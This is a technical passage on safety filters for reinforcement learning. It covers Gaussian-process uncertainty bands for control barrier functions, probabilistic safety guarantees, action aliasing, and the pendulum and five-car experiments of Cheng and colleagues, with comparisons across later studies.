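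With the kernel and noise level fixed, the estimate depends on the measured values $y$ but the variance does not. A surprising measurement therefore shifts the band without widening it, which becomes a problem when the dynamics change.

The pendulum test also doesn't match this setup. The residual $d(s)$ depends only on the state, but the pendulum's mass and length also determine how strongly the motor acts, so part of the model error depends on the action. At full torque, that part shifts the next angle by about 0.07 radians, while the error in the gravity term shifts it by less than 0.01. A GP whose only input is the state has to model the larger part as noise or as an effect of the state in which the policy chose that torque. The theorem below doesn't cover action-dependent errors.

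### How the band tightens the barrier constraint

Cheng and colleagues turn the estimate into a band,

$$\mu(s)-k\,\sigma(s)\ \le\ d(s)\ \le\ \mu(s)+k\,\sigma(s),$$

and the filter prepares for the worst residual inside it. For a barrier $h(s)=p^\top s+q$, the worst case lowers the next value of $h$ by $k\,|p|^\top\sigma(s)$, where $|p|$ contains the absolute values of the entries of $p$. The constraint in the QP becomes

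$$p^\top\big(f(s)+g(s)a+\mu(s)\big)-k\,|p|^\top\sigma(s)+q\ \ge\ (1-\eta)h(s)-\varepsilon.$$

The current state is known when the filter solves this problem, so $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are fixed numbers and the constraint remains linear in the action.

For a pendulum at 0.9 radians and a speed of 1, an exact model required a torque of $-3.9$. If the GP has learned the average error correctly but still has a standard deviation of 0.01 radians in the next angle, the filter keeps 0.02 radians in reserve at $k=2$ and needs a torque of about $-6.6$. At $k=3.7$ it needs about $-8.8$. With a standard deviation of 0.03, the two torques are $-11.9$ and $-18.7$, and the second exceeds the motor's limit of 15. A wider band protects against larger errors but can leave the filter with no action that satisfies the condition.

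### The theorem and its assumptions

Cheng and colleagues prove that if the tightened QP has a solution with zero slack at every state in the safe set, then the safe set is forward invariant with probability $1-\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability that the residual lies outside the band. If some safe states need slack, up to a largest amount $\varepsilon^{\max}$, then the enlarged set $h(s)\ge-\varepsilon^{\max}/\eta$ is forward invariant with the same probability, provided that no state in it needs more slack than $\varepsilon^{\max}$.

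The theorem gives only a probability of safety, and only if the QP is feasible and the band holds. People often summarize results like this as a "hard guarantee", but when Kushwaha and Biron call filters of this type "hard", they mean that the QP enforces the barrier condition instead of weighing it against the reward. Cheng and colleagues claim safety with probability 1 only when there is no uncertainty about the dynamics.

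### What the probability covers

Cheng and colleagues give $k=2$ for 95 percent confidence. For a normal distribution, that is the probability that the band contains the residual at one chosen state. But forward invariance covers all future steps, so for the theorem to hold with the same $\delta$, the band must contain the residual at every relevant state simultaneously.

A *union bound* gives a sufficient width for a run of fixed length. The probability that at least one of 200 checks fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, so for an overall failure probability of at most 5 percent, each check may fail with probability 0.025 percent. For a normal distribution, this requires $k\approx3.7$. If the barrier involves two residuals, such as angle and speed, the number of checks doubles and $k$ rises to about 3.8. Even 20,000 steps, or a hundred such runs, require only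 $k\approx4.7$ for one residual, because the tails of a normal distribution fall off quickly. At $k=2$, the sum for 200 checks is about 9, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1.

The union bound holds whether or not the errors are independent. If they were independent, the chance that all 200 residuals stayed in the band at $k=2$ would be about 1 in 11,000. In practice they are strongly correlated, because the pendulum moves only a little in 0.05 seconds and the residual and its estimate are both smooth functions. An error at one step therefore tends to have nearly the same size and direction at the next. If the system is at rest, the error is the same at every step, so the 95 percent probability for one step applies to the whole run. For normally distributed errors at 200 fixed states, the true probability lies between these two values.

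Correlation also makes a failure last longer. Suppose the residual exceeds the band in the dangerous direction by the same amount $e$ at every step, while the policy keeps pushing outward. The excess then acts like slack, and the margin can settle at $-e/\eta$.

A residual outside the band doesn't have to cause a violation, though. It may push the system inward, or the policy may have chosen an action well away from the limit. Even when the filter is using all the room it has, the barrier condition leaves a reserve. The next state is unsafe only if the unexpected loss of margin exceeds

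$$(1-\eta)h(s)+k\,|p|^\top\sigma(s).$$

With a margin of 0.1 radians, $\eta=0.5$, $k=2$ and a standard deviation of 0.01 radians, this is 0.07 radians, or seven standard deviations. With a margin of 0.01 radians, it is only 2.5 standard deviations. The protection is weakest near the boundary, which is where a bad policy tends to keep the system.

All of this assumes the 200 states were fixed in advance. But the states a machine reaches depend on the residual, so a run may tend toward states where the estimate is wrong. This is one reason researchers look for bands that hold at all states at once.

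### Ignorance and fresh noise

A fixed but unknown residual is different from a new random disturbance at every step. If a band contains the fixed residual everywhere in the safe set, it always will, so it is reasonable to claim safety for an unlimited time. With new disturbances at every step, the chance of failure accumulates. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) note in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that if the disturbances are unbounded, the system eventually leaves a safe set with probability 1. Cheng and colleagues assume deterministic motion in their theory but add normally distributed noise to the cars' accelerations in one of their simulations, where a probability of safety makes sense only for a stated number of steps.

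For such noise, Mestres and colleagues prove that if the barrier condition holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ at every step, given the current state, the system stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$. Guaranteeing a 95 percent chance of safety over 200 steps requires a $\delta$ of about 0.026 percent, almost the same as in the union bound. In their simulation of a four-legged robot in a narrow corridor, $\delta$ was 10 percent and a run had 20 steps, so the theory guaranteed only a 12 percent chance of staying in the corridor. The robot did far better, which Mestres and colleagues attribute partly to limited knowledge of the noise and partly to conditions that apply to one state at a time and don't account for the rest of the path.

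In another test, a real robot moved across a slanted, slippery ramp. It consistently violated the constraint with a filter that assumed no disturbance, but stayed safe in four of five runs with a filter based on 5,000 recorded steps. The result is encouraging, but five runs are too few to confirm a small failure probability.

Some methods bound the risk over several steps directly. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the probability of leaving the safe set within $K$ steps. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) bounds the risk for a controller that must also estimate its own state. A large initial margin reduces part of that risk exponentially, but a long horizon or high uncertainty weakens the bound.

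### Rules of thumb and rigorous bounds

Even at a single state, the 95 percent figure depends on the GP's assumptions. It means that 95 percent of random functions consistent with the kernel and the data lie in the band at that state. A real machine has one fixed residual, and if that residual varies more than the kernel implies, the band may miss it almost every time.

The best evidence on this comes from safe Bayesian optimization, a method for tuning settings by trial without trying dangerous ones. The SafeOpt algorithm fits a GP to the results so far and, like the filter, relies on the band, trying only settings predicted to be safe even at its lower edge. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they know of replaced the band's theoretical width with a rule of thumb, such as a constant factor of 2, 3 or 4, and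 so lost the guarantee that the theory provides.

To test whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 random functions and 10,000 noisy data sets for each, with 100 measurements per set, and used a factor of 2. On average, the function left the band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the band must have failed most of the time for some functions and hardly ever for others. The test was demanding because the measurements covered only a quarter of the interval on which the researchers checked the band, but a machine that explores also keeps reaching places without data. In a second experiment, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting.

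A rigorous factor treats the function as fixed and takes the probability over the measurement noise. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, derived one that a computer can evaluate from the data. The 2024 paper uses a closely related factor, which goes back to a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori. In standard form it is

$$\beta = B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\left(I+\frac{\mathbf K}{\lambda}\right)+2\ln\frac1\delta}.$$

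Here $R$ limits the size of the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance used in the GP. $B$ is an upper bound on the function's *norm*, a measure of how large and how jagged it is relative to the kernel. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the band $\mu\pm\beta\sigma$ contains the function at every state and for every number of measurements simultaneously, so $\beta$ doesn't have to increase for a longer run on the same data.

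In the 2021 experiments, with 50 measurements per data set, the factor ranged from about 4.2 for $\delta=0.1$ to about 5.0 for $\delta=0.0001$. When the GP used the correct kernel, the band contained the function in every trial. These factors are roughly twice the usual 2, but they can't serve as a rule of thumb because they depend on the data, the noise and $B$. When Fiedler, Menn and colleagues gave SafeOpt a rigorous factor with $\delta=0.01$ and the true norm, none of the 10,000 runs was unsafe, but 1,338 were unsafe when they entered a norm of 2.5, which was too low.

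The guarantee depends on $B$, but Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) warn in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that there is currently no reliable way to derive such a bound for a real machine from ordinary engineering knowledge. Choosing a very large value to be safe widens the band until the algorithm can no longer explore. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimates a high value from data, but its proof assumes that the unknown norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of randomly generated functions, which is also hard to check.

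The kernel can also be wrong. Fiedler and colleagues generated functions with a length-scale of 0.2 and fitted them with a GP whose length-scale was 0.5, which suits smoother functions. The band's failure rate exceeded $\delta$ for 6 of 50 functions at $\delta=0.01$, and for 13 at $\delta=0.0001$. For this common kernel, the guarantee still holds if the assumed length-scale is too short. Fiedler and colleagues also derived a band that allows for a wrong kernel, and it contained every function in every trial. But when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, the band's average width was about 95, which is too wide to be of much use to a filter.

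Fiedler, Menn and colleagues propose to base safety on two limits that engineers are more likely to know, $L$ on how steeply the function can change and $E$ on the measurement error. If a setting gave the measured value $y$, a new setting at distance $r$ must have a value of at least $y-E-Lr$. This holds with certainty if $L$ and $E$ are correct, and the GP is then used only to choose which of the safe settings to try. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) instead adjusts the band according to the errors observed so far.

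Recent work has also narrowed the band. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, separate the error due to missing data from that due to noise, whereas many earlier bounds multiply a single standard deviation by one large factor. They apply a union bound over time and a grid of states, and add a term for the gaps between grid points. They tested their method on a system with one state, $x$, and an unknown residual $e^{-x^2}\sin(10x)$. The controller had to ensure $x_{t+1}\ge0.05x_t$, which is the barrier condition for $h(x)=x$ with $\eta=0.95$. After 1,000 measurements, their band gave the controller an allowed action at more states than the older bounds, including Abbasi-Yadkori's. The method also handles correlated noise and several kinds of heavier-tailed noise, but it still requires $B$.

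### Other ways to estimate the residual

The other weakness of a GP is the amount of computation it needs. Fitting it to $N$ measurements takes on the order of $N^3$ operations, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as many operations. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by training only on the latest batch of about 1,000 points, and they note that their method accepts any estimator with a quantifiable uncertainty. The table compares the main alternatives, which make different assumptions. In it, $m$ is the number of features, $M$ is the number of networks, and the amount of computation is given as an order of magnitude for standard versions.

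| Estimator | Assumption behind the error bound | Cost of an update | Cost of a prediction with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | The kernel suits the residual, and $B$ is large enough | $N^3$ for a new fit, $N^2$ to add one point | $N^2$ |
| Bayesian linear regression | The residual is a weighted sum of known features | $m^2$ per point | $m^2$ |
| Disturbance observer | The disturbance changes no faster than a known rate | A few operations per state component | Almost nothing |
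| Neural network ensemble | Disagreement between networks reflects their error | Training $M$ networks | $M$ network evaluations |

*Bayesian linear regression* is the cheapest way to learn a lasting model if the designer knows the form of the error. In the pendulum test, the error in the next speed is exactly

$$0.05\,(4.29\sin\theta+1.91\,a),$$

so the program has only two numbers to learn, and it can include the effect of the action that the GP missed. The uncertainty then depends on the action as well, so the tightened constraint is no longer linear. It becomes a second-order cone constraint, which is still convex and which standard solvers can handle. The danger is a missing feature. If the joint also has friction and the designer left it out, more data makes the band narrower around a wrong answer.

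This method and GPs overlap. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) approximates a GP with a limited number of sine and cosine features, and its error bound includes a term for the approximation error.

A *neural network ensemble* needs no list of features. The designer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points, then uses the average of their predictions as the estimate and the spread as the uncertainty. Some methods that learn the barrier function also use such ensembles. However, the predictions can be close together and still wrong, including far from the data. Tests on held-out data can show that the uncertainty band is too narrow on average, but only for the kinds of states in those data. The factor $\beta$ does not apply to an ensemble, so the $1-\delta$ in the theorem would need a separate justification.

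A *disturbance observer* does not learn a function at all. It tracks the current value of the model error, for example by moving its estimate part of the way toward the latest sample:

$$\tilde d_{t+1}=\tilde d_t+\ell\,\big(s_{t+1}-f(s_t)-g(s_t)a_t-\tilde d_t\big), \qquad 0<\ell\le1.$$

If the true disturbance changes by at most $\nu$ per step and measurements are exact, the estimation error eventually settles at or below $\nu/\ell$. With $\nu=0.002$ and $\ell=0.5$, the filter would keep a margin of 0.004. This worst-case bound requires $\nu$ but not a kernel or a norm. Measurement noise adds to the error, and a sudden gust of wind breaks the assumption that the disturbance changes slowly. The observer also does not store estimates by location, so it has to estimate the disturbance again when the machine returns to a patch of rough ground.

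*Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2022) combines an observer with a QP filter and reports that training takes less data and computation when no model has to be learned. It tests the method in simulation and leaves tests on a real robot to future work. *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (2024) combines an observer with a learned model, so the model can represent recurring error and the observer can respond to the rest.

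## How the policy learns when its actions are corrected

In the earlier pendulum example, the pendulum is at 0.9 radians and falling outward at 1 radian per second, and a filter with an accurate model allows no torque above −3.9. If the policy proposes +10, which would push the pendulum further out, the motor applies −3.9 instead. The pendulum stays in the safe region, and the learning program receives a reasonable reward. If the program credits that reward to +10, the policy may well propose +10 again the next time.

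Only some algorithms can use the obvious fix, which is to record the torque that the motor applied. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that an *on-policy* algorithm learns only from actions that the current policy chose. It therefore has to store the proposed action, with the reward and next state that the corrected action produced. An *off-policy* algorithm can learn from any controller's actions, so it may store either the proposed or the corrected action.

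With the filter in place, every proposal between −3.9 and 15 leads to the same outcome as +10. Crediting the +10 proposal with that outcome isn't exactly a mistake, but it doesn't distinguish +10 from the other proposals. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. Many algorithms train a *critic*, a network that estimates the future reward of each action, and then shift the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. An accurate critic gives the same estimate for every torque in this range, so the policy gets no indication of which way to move and can go on proposing +10 indefinitely while the filter corrects it every time.

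### Compensating and guiding

Cheng and colleagues describe two designs. In the first, the filter only compensates for the policy's unsafe proposals:

$$u_k(s) = u^{RL}_k(s) + u^{CBF}_k\big(s,\,u^{RL}_k\big).$$

Here $k$ indexes the policy updates, $u^{RL}_k$ is the action the policy proposes, and $u^{CBF}_k$ is the correction from the QP. This design is safe under the conditions already described, but each update starts from a policy whose unsafe proposals the machine never carried out. For example, if the policy proposes to drive into an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the next update starts from the policy that proposed the collision, when it should start from the corrected action.

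The second design, which they call guiding, makes all earlier corrections part of the policy:

$$u_k(s) = u^{RL}_k(s) + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}u^{CBF}_j(s) + u^{CBF}_k\Big(s,\;u^{RL}_k+\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}u^{CBF}_j\Big).$$

In the pendulum example, the first correction is −13.9. Suppose that after one update the network outputs +9 at the same state. In the compensating design, the filter must apply another correction, of −12.9. The guiding design adds the earlier correction to the output and proposes −4.9, which the filter allows, so random exploration is now centred on actions that are close to safe.

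Each old correction depends on the policy of its time, so an exact implementation would have to store every earlier policy and solve all their QPs in sequence at every step. Cheng and colleagues instead train a second neural network, $u^{bar}_k$, to approximate the sum. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. In the first episode, sample an action from the policy at each step, solve the QP, and apply the corrected action. Store the correction with its state, and store the observed motion and reward.
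2. After the episode, update the Gaussian process that models the residual dynamics.
3. Update the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and train the second network on the stored corrections.
4. In the next episode, add the outputs of the two networks, solve the QP for whatever correction is still needed, and apply the total. Store the second network's output plus the new correction as its next training target.
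5. Repeat from step 2.

The finished controller consists of both networks and the QP. The second network's fitting errors can carry over from one version to the next because each training target contains that network's previous output.

### The performance bound

One of the learning algorithms that Cheng and colleagues use is trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much the policy's distribution of actions can change in one update. For TRPO with the exact sum of corrections, they prove

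$$J(\pi^{prop}_k)\ \ge\ J(\pi_{k-1})-\frac{2\lambda\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta_\pi.$$

The controller $\pi_{k-1}$ on the right is the one that ran in the previous iteration, with all its corrections, and $\pi^{prop}_k$ on the left is the new controller before its latest correction. TRPO limits the size of the update to $\delta_\pi$. The *advantage* of an action is how much more total reward it would bring than the previous controller's average choice in the same state. The largest absolute value of the new controller's expected advantage, over all states, is $\lambda$.

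The bound on how much worse an update can make the controller is loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the total discounted reward is at most 100. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\delta_\pi=0.01$, the bound still allows a drop of about 20. It also doesn't cover the controller that actually runs, which includes the latest correction. Cheng and colleagues consider this minor because the latest correction quickly shrinks to zero as the policy learns to propose safe actions.

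The second network invalidates the bound because it only approximates the sum of the earlier corrections. With the exact sum, the old and new controllers include the same corrections. If we treat these as fixed functions of the state, they shift both action distributions by the same amount, leaving only the difference that TRPO limits. An approximate sum can add a further difference that TRPO does not limit. The safety result still holds because the QP corrects the combined output of both networks, however bad it is.

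### Passing gradients through the quadratic program

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Emam, Notomista and colleagues object that the second network could mislead the learner wherever it is inaccurate. They also point out that the learning algorithm's loss functions ignore the corrections. The learner therefore treats a sudden intervention as a sudden change in how the machine moves, which is hard to learn. They instead treat the QP as the last layer of the policy and calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the applied one.

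For a single barrier without action limits, this calculation is short. The closed-form filter adds $m\,b/\|b\|^2$ to the proposal $\hat a$, where $m$ is the amount by which the proposal misses the condition and $b$ is the direction in which actions raise the margin. Since $m$ falls by $b^\top\hat a$ as the proposal improves, differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial\hat a}=I-\frac{b\,b^\top}{\|b\|^2}$$

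whenever the filter intervenes. This matrix removes any change along $b$ and keeps the rest. If a robot proposes to drive diagonally into a wall, the learner finds out how a different speed along the wall would affect the reward, but nothing draws the proposal away from the wall. The pendulum has only one torque, so the derivative is zero and the policy learns nothing from that state.

Action aliasing therefore affects this design as well. Markgraf and colleagues found it more harmful here than when the filter is treated as part of the environment, where an imperfect critic may still have some useful slope. They also proved that the two designs produce identical updates for certain algorithms that use stochastic policies and critics that estimate the value of states rather than individual actions.

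Emam and colleagues tested their method in two simulations, with ten runs each and no safety violations. The gradients helped only slightly for a wheeled robot among round obstacles. In the other simulation, the program controlled the fourth of five cars in a lane, and the filter could make that car brake or accelerate hard. Their method learned this task in far fewer episodes than two alternatives. One alternative used a second network to imitate the corrections, as Cheng and colleagues do. The other used a filter with neither gradients nor a second network, and it failed to learn a useful policy in several runs.

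In a transfer test, the robot trained with the filter faced 200 new arrangements of obstacles, and the filter was given the new constraints. The robot reached its goal in only 17 percent of them, compared with 81 percent for a policy trained with no obstacles and no filter. The critic had assigned low values to the places where obstacles stood during training, so the policy had learned those positions along with the task.

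To separate the two, Emam and colleagues changed how the critic is trained. Its estimate of the future reward after a step now leaves out the correction that the filter would make at the next step. The filter still corrects every applied action, so training is as safe as before. The change raised the success rate to 63 percent, and from 52 to 69 percent in a similar test with a simulated two-dimensional quadcopter.

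### Making corrections costly

A simpler remedy for action aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

$$r' = r - w\,\|\hat a-a\|^2.$$

At the pendulum's state, the penalty is now about $193w$ for a proposal of +10 and about $15w$ for a proposal of 0, so the learner can tell them apart. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) shows that this difference can determine whether a policy learns at all. In its tests, 4 of 10 runs stalled completely because the critic had become flat. A penalty on corrections removed the problem, but training the critic on the applied actions did not.

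The weight $w$ also determines how much the policy comes to depend on the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated quadcopter to fly a figure eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. They used a model predictive safety filter, which checks a planned sequence of actions rather than a barrier condition. They evaluated each policy with and without the filter. The highest possible return was 250.

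| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, $w=0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, $w=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, $w=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, $w=100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policy with $w=1$ was the best of the policies with its filter but nearly useless without it. At $w=10$ the average return dropped little with or without the filter, though it varied widely without it. Every one of these policies, including those with good returns, violated the constraints when it flew without the filter, and none did with it.

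### CBF-RL and a humanoid robot without a filter

Yang and colleagues want to do without the filter after training, partly because a walking robot has little computing time to spare and only noisy estimates of its own state. Their method, CBF-RL, filters actions during training and adds a reward for agreeing with the filter. For a proposed velocity $\hat v$ and a corrected velocity $v$, this reward is

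$$r_{cbf}=\min\big(\nabla h^\top\hat v+\alpha h,\,0\big)+\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\hat v-v\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)-1.$$

The first term is negative when the proposed action breaks the barrier condition, and it becomes more negative as the breach gets larger. The remaining terms are zero when the filter changes nothing and approach −1 for large corrections.

To find out which component matters, Yang and colleagues trained four versions of a policy that steers a point past obstacles to a goal. They trained each version in 4,096 simulated environments in parallel and tested it in 1,000 new ones with random starting points, obstacles and goals. The table gives the share of tests in which the point reached its goal.

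| Training | Filter kept | Filter removed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

A policy trained with the filter alone did worse, once the filter was removed, than one trained with neither component, which had only the task's ordinary penalties for hitting obstacles and walls. The filter had kept the first policy away from obstacles during training, so it had never needed to learn to avoid them. The reward accounts for almost all of the improvement. Adding the filter to the reward gained 8 environments in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The filter's contribution is clearer when random disturbances affect the motion. Under those disturbances, with no filter at run time, the policy trained with both reached 91.7 percent and the one trained with the reward alone reached 87.6 percent. Filtering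 also prevented violations during training and sped up learning.

Yang and colleagues then trained a policy in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran it on the real machine without a filter. The policy set the target positions of 12 lower-body joints 50 times a second. For obstacles, the barrier was the distance to the nearest cylinder. For stairs, it was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, which the toe might otherwise hit. On an indoor course, the robot changed its velocity to avoid obstacles even when the operator's command would have led to a collision. It then climbed wooden stairs with 14-centimetre risers, sensing them only through its own joints and body motion. It also climbed concrete stairs outdoors and 30-centimetre steps indoors, on which the robot caught its feet and stumbled when it used a policy trained without CBF-RL. These runs show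 that the behavior can carry over to hardware, but they don't provide a failure rate.

### Barrier values as the only safety signal

Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, leave the filter out of training as well. They train policies for connected vehicles, which share their positions and speeds, at a simulated four-way intersection. With many vehicles, the constraints a filter would have to enforce become dense and interdependent. Solving for a correction at every step is then difficult, but evaluating the constraints for given actions is much easier.

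Their method inserts the actions that all the vehicles have chosen into the barrier conditions. Let $\psi$ be the amount by which a condition is satisfied, negative if it is violated. Each condition gives a penalty that is zero for $\psi\ge0$, falls in proportion to the violation, and stops at −1 once the violation reaches a chosen threshold. Each vehicle's safety reward is the average of three such values, one for the other vehicles and one for each edge of the road. Unlike a penalty for crashing, this penalizes dangerous actions before any collision. The vehicles still collide during training, which is harmless in a simulator. DODGER, a method for avoiding moving obstacles, also carries out unfiltered actions in training.

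Xu and Alrifaee scored each policy over 60 seconds, with one point for every vehicle that reached its exit, minus one for every collision, and a small deduction for uncomfortable driving. Averaged over all settings, policies trained with the barrier reward scored 7.2, compared with −2.3 for a reward based on time to collision and −2.8 for one based on distance. With the best setting for each, the scores were 8.5 for the barrier reward, 7.7 for time to collision and 4.5 for distance. The time-to-collision reward came close when well tuned, so the main advantage of the barrier reward is that it needs less tuning.

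They also calculated how strongly a filter would have corrected the finished policies' actions, without applying the corrections. The best barrier-trained policy would have needed a correction of 1.3 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for the best time-to-collision policy and 10.0 percent for the best distance policy. The barrier-trained policy's actions mostly satisfied the conditions, but forward invariance requires every action to satisfy them.

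### What remains when the filter is gone

The theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to a point whose velocity the controller sets directly. It bounds how far the margin can fall when a controller that always satisfies the continuous-time barrier condition acts in discrete steps. The filtered actions satisfy that condition by construction. A network that has learned to imitate them may violate it in some states, and the bound then no longer applies. The 92.7 percent success rate therefore comes from testing rather than from the theorem, and it applies to environments like those in the test.

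A measurement can still yield a statistical guarantee. Kushwaha and Biron freeze a trained policy, run it in new episodes, and use an exact binomial test to bound the probability that an episode is unsafe. The test needs no model of the machine and works with or without a filter, but the guarantee only covers the conditions in those episodes. Of 120 policies they tested from other training methods, 78 passed without a filter and 114 passed with a filter added after training.

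Adding a filter after training doesn't always make a policy safe. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) compares several filters on ten unsafe driving policies. Only the filters with a backup policy avoided every collision, both on the map used in training and on a new one. Traffic also flowed faster with them, at about 1.2 vehicles per second compared with 0.87 without a filter, because collisions no longer took vehicles off the road.

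### What filtering gains and costs

The clearest gain is that training loses almost no trials to crashes. In a quadcopter simulation by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, policies that trained with the filter and started every episode from a safe state reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than ordinary training. Only about 0.2 percent of their training steps violated a constraint, compared with 83 percent in ordinary training. Each step took about five times as long to compute, but this matters less on a real machine, where trials are slow and expensive.

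*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering need not lower the performance a policy can eventually reach, although many researchers have assumed that it does. If the filter blocks only actions after which safety could no longer be guaranteed, an optimal policy for the filtered system, run with the same filter, performs as well as the best policy that is always safe. The researchers tested approximations of such a filter on a simulated wheeled robot. The version that simulated a backup policy allowed no violations in five runs of each of two tasks, and the final returns matched or exceeded those of unfiltered training. Learning was much faster than without a filter when the robot had to circle quickly near a wall, but hardly faster when the direct route to the goal was often safe.

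The theorem requires a perfect filter and rules of motion that never change. A barrier condition with a low decay rate is stricter than a perfect filter, because it also blocks fast approaches from which the machine could still have stopped. If the best behavior involves such an approach, the policy can't learn it. Even a perfect filter has to stay in place after training, since the theorem covers the policy and filter together.

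Filtering also makes the policy's training data one-sided. A poor policy may spend a lot of time at the boundary, but it can only take actions there that the filter allows. It gets no data from outside the safe set, so it doesn't learn to recover if a gust of wind pushes the machine out. With a strict filter, the policy may rarely get close to the boundary.

Too little variation in actions can also make the filter's own model inaccurate. Kushwaha and Biron fitted a model to data from a controller whose actions varied only slightly at random, and set the filter's error margin to cover about 95 percent of the model's errors. When they trained new policies, which acted differently, coverage fell as low as 3 percent. The model had learned the wrong sign for the effect of one of a quadcopter's four motors. Much larger random variations during data collection raised coverage to between 88 and 96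 percent on the quadcopter tasks, but those data have to be collected before there is a reliable filter to make the variations safe.

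## What the pendulum and car-following experiments showed

Cheng and colleagues tested their algorithm on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and driving one car in a line of five. On each task they ran two learning algorithms, TRPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which is off-policy and relies on a critic. They ran each algorithm with and without the filter, and the filtered versions used the guiding design with its second network.

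### The pendulum

The pendulum was the one from the earlier examples, with a safe range of 1 radian on either side, a torque limit of 15 and a filter whose nominal model put the mass and length 40 percent too high. The reward at each step was

$$r=-\left(\theta^2+0.1\,\dot\theta^2+0.001\,a^2\right),$$

so the best possible value was zero, with the pendulum upright and still and the motor off. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would reward the pendulum for falling.)

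With the filter, the pendulum never left the safe region during training with either algorithm, whereas both algorithms violated the limit severely without it. The filtered versions also came close to the best possible reward very quickly. The unfiltered ones sometimes found equally good policies, but more slowly and less reliably.

Cheng and colleagues also plot the pendulum's angle in one representative trial for the first and last policy of each filtered algorithm. Under the first policy, the pendulum went to the edge of the safe region and stayed there. Holding it there, at 1 radian, takes a torque of about 4.2 against gravity and reduces the reward by about 1 point per step, so this early behavior was safe but useless. Under the last policy, the pendulum quickly came upright and the filter made no corrections.

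### Five cars in a line

In the second task, five cars drive along a straight road and the program controls the acceleration of the fourth. It has to save fuel in congested traffic without hitting the car in front or being hit from behind. Each car's speed changes at the rate

$$\dot v=a-0.1v,$$

where $a$ is the acceleration command and the last term is drag. As a measure of fuel, the reward subtracts $v\max(a,0)$ at every step. It also subtracts $500/x$ for a gap of $x$ metres to either neighbor, but only if that gap is 3 metres or less. At 30 metres per second, a car needs $a=3$ just to cancel drag, which costs 90 points per step. A gap of 3 metres costs another 167 points, and a gap of 2 metres costs 250. The 3-metre distance was therefore a soft constraint, which the policy could trade against fuel. The filter separately enforced a gap of 2 metres.

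The paper's appendix gives the rules for the other drivers. The second and third cars aim for 30 metres per second and brake when the gap $x$ to the car ahead is 6 metres or less:

$$a=4(30-v)-20x \ \text{ if } x\le 6, \qquad a=4(30-v)\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The fifth car follows a similar rule, but it uses its distance to the *third* car, brakes at 12 metres or less, and has a factor of 10 instead of 20. None of the other drivers reacts to the fourth car, not even the fifth, which is directly behind it, so nothing the policy does can make them slow down. If the fifth car catches up, the fourth has to accelerate or be hit.

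Two of the printed rules look odd. The braking term grows with the gap, from 20 at 1 metre to 120 at 6 metres, whereas a sensible driver would brake harder as the gap shrinks. The lead car's acceleration is $30-10\sin(0.2t)$, which would push its average speed toward 300 metres per second. That expression was presumably meant as a target speed, which would vary between 20 and 40 metres per second in a cycle of about 31 seconds and so produce the congestion.

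The filter used a slightly wrong version of these rules, with 3.5 in place of 4, 18 in place of 20, and no drag. The drag it left out slows a car by 3 metres per second squared at 30 metres per second. Gaussian noise also disturbed every car's acceleration, but the fourth car had access to the position, speed and acceleration of every other car.

No gap fell below 2 metres under either algorithm with the filter, whereas almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. The smallest gaps under unfiltered DDPG were so far below zero that their curve falls outside the plot. A negative gap means one car has driven through another, so the simulation evidently continued after a crash.

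TRPO learned faster with the filter and ended with higher rewards, although in some experiments it found a comparable policy without one. DDPG scored better with the filter but never learned to drive well. It still stayed safe throughout, which is the most informative result of the car test because the theory predicts it. The proof that the filter works makes no assumption about the quality of the policy.

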